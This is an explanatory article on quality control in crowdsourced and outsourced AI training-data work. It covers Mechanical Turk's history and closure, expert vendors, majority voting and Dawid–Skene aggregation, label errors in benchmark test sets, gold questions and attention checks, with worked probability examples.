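# Quality control in crowdsourced and outsourced AI data work: what failed, what held up, and what carries over to writing tasks and graders

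## How AI developers buy human judgement, and the ways it goes wrong

Companies that build AI models buy human judgement in bulk. They pay people to label what is in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, write the answers a good chatbot would give, and write criteria for scoring answers. Developers use the results to train and test models. Most of this work is done by contractors the developer never meets, whose mistakes and shortcuts can end up in a model. Quality control is how developers check whether the work is good.

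The requester is the person or company that posts the work and pays for it. A label is one worker's answer about one item, such as a category, a rating or a choice between two outputs. A vendor is a company that recruits and manages workers and sells the finished data to AI developers.

### From an open marketplace to specialist vendors

For two decades the best-known place to buy labels was Amazon Mechanical Turk, named after an 18th-century chess machine with a human player inside. According to IEEE Spectrum, it grew out of an internal Amazon system for distributing work that was easy for people but hard to automate, and Jeff Bezos decided to sell the method to other companies. Amazon opened it to the public on 2 November 2005. The launch notice from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (AWS, 2005), gave naming objects in photographs as an example of a simple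 job that people still did far better than computers. Mechanical Turk let programmers write software that sent such questions to people and collected the answers.

Requesters used Amazon Mechanical Turk for labelling, transcription and surveys, and mostly paid a few cents a job. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but that was never a recent count, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon has not said how many workers were still active at the end. In 2018 AWS tried to reposition the site as a labelling tool within SageMaker, its machine-learning service. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

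In late August some Mechanical Turk users saw a banner saying that Amazon had decided to close the service "following an assessment". Kauffman (2026) reproduces the full text in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Amazon has given no further reason. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), its workers also became unavailable through two related AWS products, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI.

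Mechanical Turk left most of the checking to the requester. Other companies sold managed labelling, in which the customer hands over raw data and instructions and gets finished labels back. One of the larger ones, Figure Eight, started in San Francisco in 2007 as CrowdFlower and delivered 325 million human judgements in 2018, according to Appen, the Sydney data company that bought it. When chatbots arrived, Scale AI and Surge AI paid thousands of people to write what a helpful assistant would say and to rate its answers.

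That kind of rating produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn from many rounds of trial and error. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down in detail what good work looks like. The journalist Josh Dzieza traced this shift in a long article, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

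In this newer trade, developers often buy a task together with its grader. A task is a problem for an AI model, along with its instructions and the environment the model works in. The grader scores the model's output, and may be a set of automatic tests, a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a prompt for another model that judges the output.

More figures are public about Mercor than about any other vendor. It began in 2023 as a hiring site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed its business after AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and described a network of more than five million experts. Far fewer work on any given day. *The work of helping AI destroy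 work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, puts the number at 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. It passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training. Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 are similar middlemen, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

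Pay has risen far above a few cents. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and $120 for a software engineer, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers still use the general crowd too. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

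### One item, from posting to payment

On Mechanical Turk, a requester who wanted to know the colour of the car in each of 10,000 photographs posted 10,000 separate small jobs, which Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. According to AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, the requester chose the reward, the number of workers who could label each photograph, and any qualifications those workers needed, such as a location or a good record on earlier jobs.

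Workers then browsed a list showing each job's title, description, reward and time limit. They could preview a job and skip it if the pay looked poor. A worker who accepted one looked at the photograph, chose "black" and submitted the answer. The requester could then approve or reject the submission, and approval released the money. If the requester did neither within a set time, the site approved the submission automatically, according to AWS's *The Amazon Mechanical Turk marketplace*. Workers could therefore be paid without anyone looking at their answers.

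According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, Amazon charged the requester 20% of the reward, with a minimum of one cent per answer, and a further 20% on jobs that ten or more people answered. At five cents a label and three workers per photograph, labelling the 10,000 cars would have cost $1,500 in rewards and $300 in fees. With ten workers per photograph, the total would have been $7,000.

More people handle an item when a developer buys it through a vendor. Dzieza followed a content marketer, identified as Katya, who had lost her work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting that paid from $45 an hour. The advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her by webcam. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal responses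 and a "detailed checklist of criteria" for each response, as quoted in Briefly's English excerpt, *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*. Each item took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped without warning two days after she started and never resumed.

### What the buyer cannot see

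In both cases the worker knows things about the work that the buyer does not. Economists split this problem in two. One part, hidden quality, is what the seller knows about the goods before the sale. George Akerlof described its effects in a 1970 paper on "lemons", the American word for bad used cars. Suppose a careful label is worth ten cents to a requester and takes eight cents' worth of a worker's time, while a careless label is worth two cents and takes one. If half the workers are careful and the requester cannot tell which, an average label is worth six cents, so the requester will pay no more than that. Careful workers then lose money and leave. The market is left with mostly careless labels, worth two cents each, even though trade in careful labels could have benefited both sides.

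The problem of hidden effort arises after the worker is hired. A capable worker can study a photograph or glance at it, and can read a whole contract or skim the first page, and the buyer gets an answer that looks the same either way. Paying per item encourages workers to hurry, while paying by the hour encourages them to take longer than they need, which may be why vendors want monitoring software. Hourly pay also doesn't reward care itself. Screening workers before they start helps with hidden quality but does little about hidden effort, because someone who passes an entry test can still stop trying afterwards.

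A vendor takes on part of this problem but also adds to it. The vendor cannot watch every contractor, and the developer cannot watch the vendor, which earns money on work that passes the developer's checks.

### Five failures behind one wrong label

Suppose a requester knows that the car in a photograph is dark blue but gets back the label "black". The mismatch could have at least five causes.

| Failure | What it means | How the car became "black" | Remedy that fits |
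|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The worker tried and got it wrong | The photograph was dim and the worker misjudged the paint | More opinions, better images, training |
| Real ambiguity | The item or the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer | The car has a blue body and a black roof, and the instructions do not mention roofs | Clearer instructions, or a record of the disagreement |
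| Low effort | The worker could have done it properly and did not try | The worker clicked the first option on every photograph | Tests during the work, with pay that depends on them |
| Fraud about who is working | The person at the keyboard is not the person the buyer approved | The account holder passed a colour test, then rented the account to someone who had not | Identity checks |
| AI-written work | The worker used a language model against the rules | The worker gave the photograph to a chatbot and copied its reply | Detection, deterrence, or a job that leaves less to gain from a chatbot |

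The label is identical in all five rows, so the requester needs other information to tell them apart. If four other people look at the dim photograph, most will probably say blue. They will split on the two-tone car, and hiring forty more people will only measure that split more precisely. Low effort often shows in a worker's whole record, for example as the same button pressed two hundred times in a row, but rarely in a single answer. Managed vendors, including Scale AI, also encounter low effort.

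Applying the wrong remedy does harm. For example, rejecting the answer about the two-tone car punishes a worker for a gap in the requester's instructions. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* told requesters to reject only work that clearly involved no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise honest mistakes or the results of unclear instructions. This is sensible advice, but a requester can follow it only after working out which failure has occurred.

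With fraud and AI-written work, unlike the other failures, the label may well be correct, but the buyer loses the independent human judgement it paid for. Current models can usually name the colour of a car, but if three workers send the photograph to the same chatbot, the buyer gets three matching answers that are in effect one. The same happens when one person runs three accounts. A developer that wants to learn where people disagree with its model gains nothing from an answer the model could have produced itself, even a correct one. When the work is prose, AI use is also harder to spot than carelessness, because a chatbot's paragraph looks as if someone put effort into it. Researchers were already trying to measure AI use on Mechanical Turk in 2023.

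### When a check holds up

Almost any check catches someone when it is first introduced. A check holds up if it still separates good work from bad once workers know about it, the buyer can afford it, and its false positive rate (the share of honest workers or submissions it wrongly flags) is tolerable.

Workers can learn about trick questions from one another, as they did about the closure Amazon announced. Only a fraction of them saw Amazon's banner, and most of the workers Kauffman came across had heard the news from other workers through online groups and forums.

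The relative cost of review depends on what is being reviewed. A reviewer paid $15 an hour who spends one minute checking a five-cent label costs the requester five times the price of the label. If a specialist paid $150 an hour takes three hours to write a rubric, an hour of review by a second specialist at the same rate adds a third to the bill, which a developer may well accept.

Most workers are honest in most batches, so a check's false positives can outnumber the bad submissions it catches. If 50 of 1,000 submissions are bad, and a check catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the good ones, then 95 of the 140 flagged submissions will be good. Kauffman, who worked on Mechanical Turk full time and later helped to organise its workers, describes security rules that could ban people for sharing an internet address, including members of the same household. Most workers guarded their approval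 ratings closely and avoided requesters they thought unfair, as AWS warned its customers. A check that flags too many honest people can therefore drive careful workers away and leave the requester with more of the careless ones, which is the decline Akerlof described.

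## Asking several workers the same question

A requester who doubts a label can pay several workers to label the same item and then combine their answers, which researchers call redundancy. The requester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, and at a few cents a label, redundancy usually costs less than an expert's time. It helps more when the workers make different mistakes than when they make the same ones.

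### When the majority is right

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. If three workers are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a car is blue or black, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for five workers gives 83.7%.

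| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) points out that voting improves on a single worker only if workers are right more than half the time. Below that, more votes make the answers less accurate. Each extra vote also adds less than the one before. At six cents a label, including Amazon's fee, going from one label to three on 10,000 car photographs costs $1,200 and adds about 840 right answers. Going from three to five costs another $1,200 and adds about 530.

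These figures assume that the workers' errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake on a photograph makes the next worker no more likely to repeat it. If three of the five workers instead copy their answers from the same outside source, such as a shared language model, the source's answer always wins the vote. If the source is right 70% of the time, so is the majority, and the requester has paid for five labels to get the accuracy of one. If only two of the five copy, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, the same as with three independent workers.

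Workers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. A dim photograph or a badly written instruction misleads most people in the same direction. Engineers have met the same problem in programs that separate teams wrote independently. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for groups of AI models, and it applies equally to people. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' results, the variance of the share who are right is p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ at zero, the variance approaches zero as the number of voters grows. With ρ at 0.2, it never falls below the variance for five independent voters, however many people the requester hires.

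### Giving better workers more weight

A majority vote also gives every worker equal weight. If three workers are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the requester would do better to use only the best worker's answers. But it is hard to identify that worker without knowing the right answers.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a solution long before crowdsourcing existed. They were interested in errors in patient records, where the patient's true response may never be available. Their model describes each observer by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer when the true label is blue, how often when it is black, and so on. It estimates these tables and the true labels together:

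1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, usually from the share of votes each answer received.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and count how often each worker gave each answer to each kind of item. This fills in the confusion matrices and shows how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to work out again how probable each label is for each item. For each possible label, start with how common it is, then multiply by the rate at which each worker gives the answer they gave when that label is the true one. Scale the results so that they add up to one.
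4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization, or EM. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". But according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), it finds only a locally best solution, so a different first guess can lead to a different result.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example where step 3 overturns the majority vote. A word has meaning A in 20% of sentences and meaning B in 80%, and three workers label one of those sentences.

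| Worker | Says A when A is true | Says A when B is true | Answer here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | A |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | A |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | B |

The product for meaning A is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. For meaning B it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. B therefore has a probability of 89%, even though two of the three workers chose A. This is partly because B is the more common meaning, but B's probability would still be 66% if the two were equally common, since worker 3 rarely says B when the answer is A.

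The same calculation handles some bad workers automatically. Someone who answers A nine times out of ten regardless of the sentence has no effect on the result. Someone who reliably gives the wrong answer to a two-way question is as informative as someone who is always right, once the pattern shows up in the matrix. But if too many workers behave like that, the model cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

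According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that each worker behaves the same way throughout and that items with the same true label are equally hard. Its most important assumption is that workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality, but one that has been widely used in crowdsourcing.

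Copying can make this method harmful. In the example with five workers, the three copiers always agree with one another, while each of the two honest workers matches them on only 58% of items (0.7 × 0.7 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.3 when both are wrong). The best fit to these answers therefore rates the copiers as almost perfect and the honest workers as barely better than a coin toss, so the requester might dismiss the honest workers.

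Many newer methods allow for differences in item difficulty, but most still assume independence, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which proposes modelling the dependence directly for AI judges. The assumption may also affect how reliable these methods' probabilities are. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared those probabilities with the known answers in 39 human-labelled datasets. A method is well calibrated if the labels it rates 80% certain are right about 80% of the time. Majority voting, with the vote share read as a probability, was underconfident and off by 12 percentage points on average. Dawid–Skene was overconfident and off by 13.6 points. Shared errors would produce that kind of overconfidence, because the model treats each matching label as independent evidence,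 but the paper leaves the effect of dependence to later work. A simple correction, which requires a set of items with known answers, reduced Dawid–Skene's calibration error to 5.9 points.

A plain vote may be good enough when the workers are fairly accurate. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain vote among 10 to 20 such workers beat Dawid–Skene and similar models.

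### What cheap labels achieved in 2008

Early evidence from Mechanical Turk was encouraging. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten labels per item. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

In one task, workers rated the emotions in newspaper headlines. On average, it took the combined ratings of four workers to agree with the experts as well as another expert did. Two workers were enough for anger or sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. In another task, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, and a vote of ten workers matched the expert answer 89.7% of the time. In a third, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose among three meanings. The vote differed from the official answers only once, when nine out of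 ten workers correctly identified an Egyptian president as the head of a country and the official answer wrongly listed him as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also tried weighting workers by their confusion matrices, which they estimated from items with expert answers rather than with EM. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0% on the sentence pairs and 3.4% on a task about the order of events. All the questions in the study were short and had a fixed set of answers or a numerical scale, and workers in 2008 had no chatbot to consult.

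Sheng and colleagues asked whether a buyer should spend money on another label for an old item or on labelling a new one. They took 12 existing datasets and simulated the workers, keeping each correct label with a fixed probability and otherwise flipping it. They then trained classifiers on the resulting labels. In one comparison, workers were right 60% of the time and an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label. Buying five labels per item and taking the majority gave better results for the money than buying a single label per item on 11 of the datasets, and the two methods tied on the other. When workers were more accurate and unlabelled items were free, labelling new items could be the better choice.

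Choosing which items to label again also improved accuracy. Average accuracy was 73.7% when extra labels were spread evenly and 79.5% when they were concentrated on items where both the votes so far and the software's predictions were uncertain. But Sheng and colleagues simulated workers who made independent errors, and they expected real workers' errors to be correlated.

### Errors that survived in well-known test sets

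Developers compare models on test sets, whose labels serve as the correct answers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test sets. Software flagged labels that looked wrong given a model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in two very large datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

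Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, had 2,916 errors among the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing. For 1,428 of those errors, most workers agreed on a different label. For the rest, workers saw both of the suggested objects, saw neither, or reached no majority. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged. A few of the new labels were also wrong, even though all five workers had agreed on them.

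A more thorough check found about twice as many errors in ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and had them check all 50,000 images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. The original label often came from the search query that had retrieved the image, regardless of what else the image showed.

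One of the errors shows why a bigger crowd would not have solved the problem. ImageNet labelled a photograph of a sidewinder as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They note that voting reduces random errors but does not remove biases that annotators share. They also cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for such fine distinctions. Their own team was trained and in constant contact, but kept finding cases that its instructions did not cover and had to revise the instructions repeatedly.

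Mistakes of this sort can also collect among the hard questions in a test set, which developers care about most. A developer may find hard questions by keeping the items that models get wrong, but those include items with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that when this filter was strict, most of the items it kept were mislabeled or were scenes with several objects.

### Agreement and accuracy

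Requesters who cannot check every label often report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often workers give the same answer to the same item. Raw agreement can flatter them, because people who guess will sometimes match. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two workers label 100 photographs, half of blue cars and half of black ones, and each is independently right 90% of the time. They should both be right on 81 photographs and both be wrong on one, so they should agree on 82. Each says "blue" half the time, so they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

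If the same two workers label 95 blue cars and five black ones, just as accurately as before, they still agree on 82. But each now says "blue" 86% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa drops to 0.25. A requester who requires a fixed minimum kappa might reject these workers only because black cars were rare. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that good data does not require high chance-corrected agreement.

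High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Two people who answer every one of a set of yes-or-no questions wrongly have a kappa of 1. Copying can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Five workers who are each right 70% of the time, working independently, will be unanimous on about 17% of items, and their majority vote will be right 83.7% of the time. If three of them copy a source that is also right 70% of the time, unanimity rises to 37% and the vote's accuracy falls to 70%. A requester who tracked only agreement would think the work had improved. Paying workers for agreement gives them another reason to choose the same answer, even if it is wrong.

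Passonneau and Carpenter's data show that a model can be confident in its labels even on a task where trained annotators often disagree. For each of 45 words, trained students had labelled the word's meaning in about 1,000 sentences, and on 20 of the words their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.5. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence on Mechanical Turk and applied the Dawid–Skene model. For 42 of the 45 words, the model was more than 99% confident in at least 80% of its labels. Each finished label cost 33 cents, against 70 cents for the students'. That is good value if the labels are right, but the overconfidence that Singer and colleagues found is a reason to doubt the 99% figure.

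### Keeping the disagreement

Low agreement sometimes comes from a fault in the question. A majority vote on the two-tone car would record one colour and omit the other. Judgements about writing or manners leave even more room for reasonable people to differ.

Some researchers therefore argue that requesters should keep disagreement and treat it as information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes errors, which come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or different values. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely due to error. Yet large public datasets of this kind typically record one person's choice or a single consensus. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer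 and 40% a gentle one, a chatbot trained on the consensus is trained only on the majority's preference.

Some evidence suggests that such differences are more than slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of an item's difficulty, each annotator's habits, and the interaction between the two. In its case study, some annotators were persistently stricter than others when judging their colleagues' labels, which random mistakes would not produce. But consistency doesn't make an annotator right, because someone who misunderstood the instructions from the start would also be consistent.

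The main argument against keeping disagreement is that much of it is error, so a dataset that preserves every answer also preserves the mistakes. A snake in an ImageNet photograph belongs to one species, however people vote. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces both positions through the research literature and does not assume in advance that disagreement is either signal or noise. Small samples also make disagreement hard to measure. If five workers split three to two, the share of all workers who would side with the three could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so a requester who wants to know how opinion divides needs many more labels than one who wants a single answer.

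Storing each worker's answer makes sense whether or not disagreement is just noise, because a requester can compute a majority later but cannot recover votes that nobody saved. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) keeps the individual votes for street scenes and other photographs. One vehicle, for example, is labeled 69% van, 8% truck and 22% "can't solve". Sheng and colleagues found that even when all disagreement was noise and workers were right 60% of the time, training on the split votes did at least as well as training on the majority answer, and usually better.

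However, the requester has to ask workers for their reasons, or check how they do on items with known answers, to tell an honest dissenter from someone clicking at random.

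## Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question is an item whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary work to test the worker. It lets the requester compare each worker's answers with the correct ones rather than with other workers' answers. In the earlier example, where three of five workers copied the same source, the requester would see, with enough gold questions, that the copiers were no more accurate than the two honest workers.

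### How requesters build and score them

To test people labelling car colours, a requester might have an expert label 100 photographs and mix them in with the other 10,000. These gold photographs should look like the rest so that workers treat them the same way. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 such questions per job, with roughly equal numbers for each answer. If 90 of the 100 gold cars were black, someone who always clicked "black" would score 90%.

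Appen's system still works much as it did under the CrowdFlower name. Workers first take a quiz of test questions, and those who pass get pages of ordinary work, each with one test question by default. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, a worker whose accuracy ever drops below the requester's minimum loses access to the job, and the system disregards all of that worker's answers and replaces them with answers from someone who has stayed above the minimum. Other platforms let requesters choose a milder penalty. In an example from the documentation of Toloka, another labelling platform, a worker who has answered more than seven test items and got fewer than 75% right cannot work on that project for ten days.

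Appen shows each worker a test question only once, so the number of test questions limits how many items one worker can label. With 100 test questions and ten items per page, the quiz uses ten questions. The other 90, at one per page, last for 90 pages, or 810 ordinary items. A requester who wants three labels for each of 10,000 photographs would need at least 38 workers.

Requesters can also use gold questions to train workers. Appen asks requesters to write a reason for each answer, which workers see when they get the question wrong. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that using visible gold to train people who draw boxes around objects in images improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7% over the baseline. But workers who have seen an answer can share it with others.

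### What ten questions can tell

Suppose a requester uses ten gold questions, each with four possible answers, and sets the pass mark at seven. If a worker answers each question correctly with probability p, the probability of getting exactly k right is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding this up for k from 7 to 10 gives the probability of passing. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.987, while someone who guesses at random passes with probability 0.0035, or about once in 285 attempts.

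Ten questions are much worse at sorting the workers in between.

| Worker's accuracy | Passes with 7 of 10 | Passes with 35 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| 60% | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| 25% (guessing) | 0.35% | effectively zero |

With fifty gold questions, a requester can distinguish fairly well between a worker who is 60% accurate and one who is 80% accurate. But if one item in ten is gold, a worker has to complete about 500 items to answer fifty gold questions, and by then a bad worker has answered many of the other 450 or so wrongly.

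Gold scores probably overstate workers' accuracy too. Requesters choose gold questions with clear answers, because unclear ones would be unfair, so ambiguous items such as dim photographs and two-tone cars tend to stay in the ordinary work. A worker who gets 90% of the gold questions right may do worse on the rest.

### When workers know which items are tests

The guesser in that example cannot tell which questions are gold. Suppose instead that a guesser recognises each gold question with probability 0.7, answers the recognised ones correctly and guesses the rest. The chance of answering each gold question correctly is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, and the guesser passes about 83% of the time, although the ordinary work is still only 25% accurate. If the guesser gets one in ten of the recognised questions wrong, the chance of passing is still 66%.

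Gold questions cost money to make, so requesters reuse a small set, and workers may remember the ones they have seen and tell others. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters is Gold* that workers who pool what they have seen can work out which items are probably tests, even when the tests look exactly like ordinary work. They took the logs of two real CrowdFlower jobs, in which people had classified sentences from political texts, and simulated every worker colluding and making an effort only on suspected gold. The simulated workers could skip about half the questions on one job and, under some settings, about four-fifths on the other, while their average accuracy on the gold stayed above the 70% pass mark.

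That simulation assumed the worst about workers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), by the same researchers, estimated that workers would save a negligible amount of time if only 10% of them colluded. It also reported an experiment in which 244 real workers decided whether customer reviews of clothes and shoes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group could see which questions were gold. These workers spent longer on the gold questions but did not neglect the rest, and their overall accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4% for a group that could not see which were gold. Both groups took about the same time per page. Workers who saw unreliable gold markings performed no differently from the group that saw none.

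Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have made the work less stressful. But the workers knew that the requester had supplied the markings, so their situation differed from that of someone trying to cheat. The researchers left open whether workers would adopt such a tool on their own, so it is still unknown how much damage workers do on live jobs by pooling their knowledge of the tests.

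Writing more gold questions helps but is expensive. Checco and colleagues cite an estimate that writing gold for one kind of task costs more than four times the minimum wage. At that rate, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job that pays minimum wage. Always choosing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. Keeping the same workers for longer looked more promising, because fewer people then see each question.

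### Making gold from known mistakes

Software can generate some gold questions. *Programmatic Gold*, a 2011 paper by Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues at CrowdFlower, proposed altering items that already have trusted answers so that each contains a known error. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains that people first audit earlier work to choose the alterations.

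Suppose workers check whether a catalogue lists the right colour for each car, and an audit finds that they often accept "black" for dark blue cars. Software can make gold questions that target this mistake by taking cars correctly listed as dark blue and changing the listing to "black". The right answer for each altered item is now "incorrect", so no expert has to look at it again. Workers who miss one can get feedback on that specific mistake. Developers can test a grader similarly by giving it a solution with a known fault.

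Generated gold questions test only for mistakes that someone has already noticed. They also don't necessarily stop workers from pooling what they know, since Checco and colleagues argue that workers can still recognise generated questions that are too much alike. They describe gold that is always new and sufficiently varied as an ideal solution, but say it takes careful and costly design.

### Work with no single right answer

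Gold questions are harder to write when reasonable people can disagree about the answer. For a job that rates the mood of tweets, Appen lets the requester accept both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" as correct. This is fairer to honest workers but makes guessing easier. With five possible ratings, accepting two instead of one raises a guesser's chance of getting at least seven out of ten questions right from under 0.1% to 5.5%.

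When people choose the better of two chatbot answers, a requester can use pairs where nearly everyone would make the same choice as gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes a way to find such pairs. These questions should expose people who click at random, but they reveal little about how carefully someone weighs two answers of similar quality.

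Pass marks vary widely. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) required workers who judged conversations to pass a quiz on the definitions, then gave them hidden tests with answers checked by experts. It excluded only those who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which concerns early signs of danger in videos, required more than 98% agreement with experts on the category labels for 50 videos, and ended up with seven annotators. A 30% mark removes only the worst workers, while a 98% mark selects people who judge almost exactly as the experts do, which makes it unsuitable if the requester wants to know how opinions differ.

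Gold questions are even harder to use for long written work. At $450 per specialist-written rubric, 100 gold rubrics would cost $45,000. A worker could then write an equally good rubric with hardly a sentence in common with the specialist's, so somebody would have to read both. Checco and colleagues mention a partial solution from Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), who added questions with checkable answers to subjective jobs and designed them to take as much effort as the job itself. For example, someone rating an essay might also have to state how many sources it cites. A correct count suggests that the worker looked through the essay, but the rating could still be careless.

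### Attention checks measure reading

An attention check is a survey item with an obvious or instructed answer, such as "click 'Strongly disagree' for this question". It resembles a gold question, but it tests whether someone is reading, not whether they can do the work. In a snake-labelling job, someone who cannot tell a sidewinder from a horned viper can pass every attention check, and an expert can fail by skimming.

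The rules in Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* reflect this difference. An attention check on Prolific must not require prior knowledge, rely on memory or use small print. In studies of five minutes or longer, researchers can reject a submission only if the participant fails at least two checks. Suppose attentive people fail 5% of checks and careless people fail 50%, with each result independent of the others. Rejecting everyone who fails a single check would exclude 5% of attentive people and 50% of careless ones. Rejecting only people who fail both of two checks would lower those rates to 0.25% and 25%, so the rule protects attentive participants but lets more careless ones through.

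People who are paying attention can fail a check even when its statement is absurd. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to think aloud as they answered items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", and some gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would have marked as careless. Prolific tells researchers not to use a check if someone could justify an unexpected answer.

It is also unclear how well these checks measure attention. *Checking the Checkers* (Gordon and Cozzolino, 2024) found that every type of check studied was strongly related to specific measures of attention, but the most common type was very poor at telling attentive people from inattentive ones. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines a survey that gave each respondent four checks. Results on the four checks correlated only modestly, so a respondent who passed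 any one of them was not necessarily attentive.

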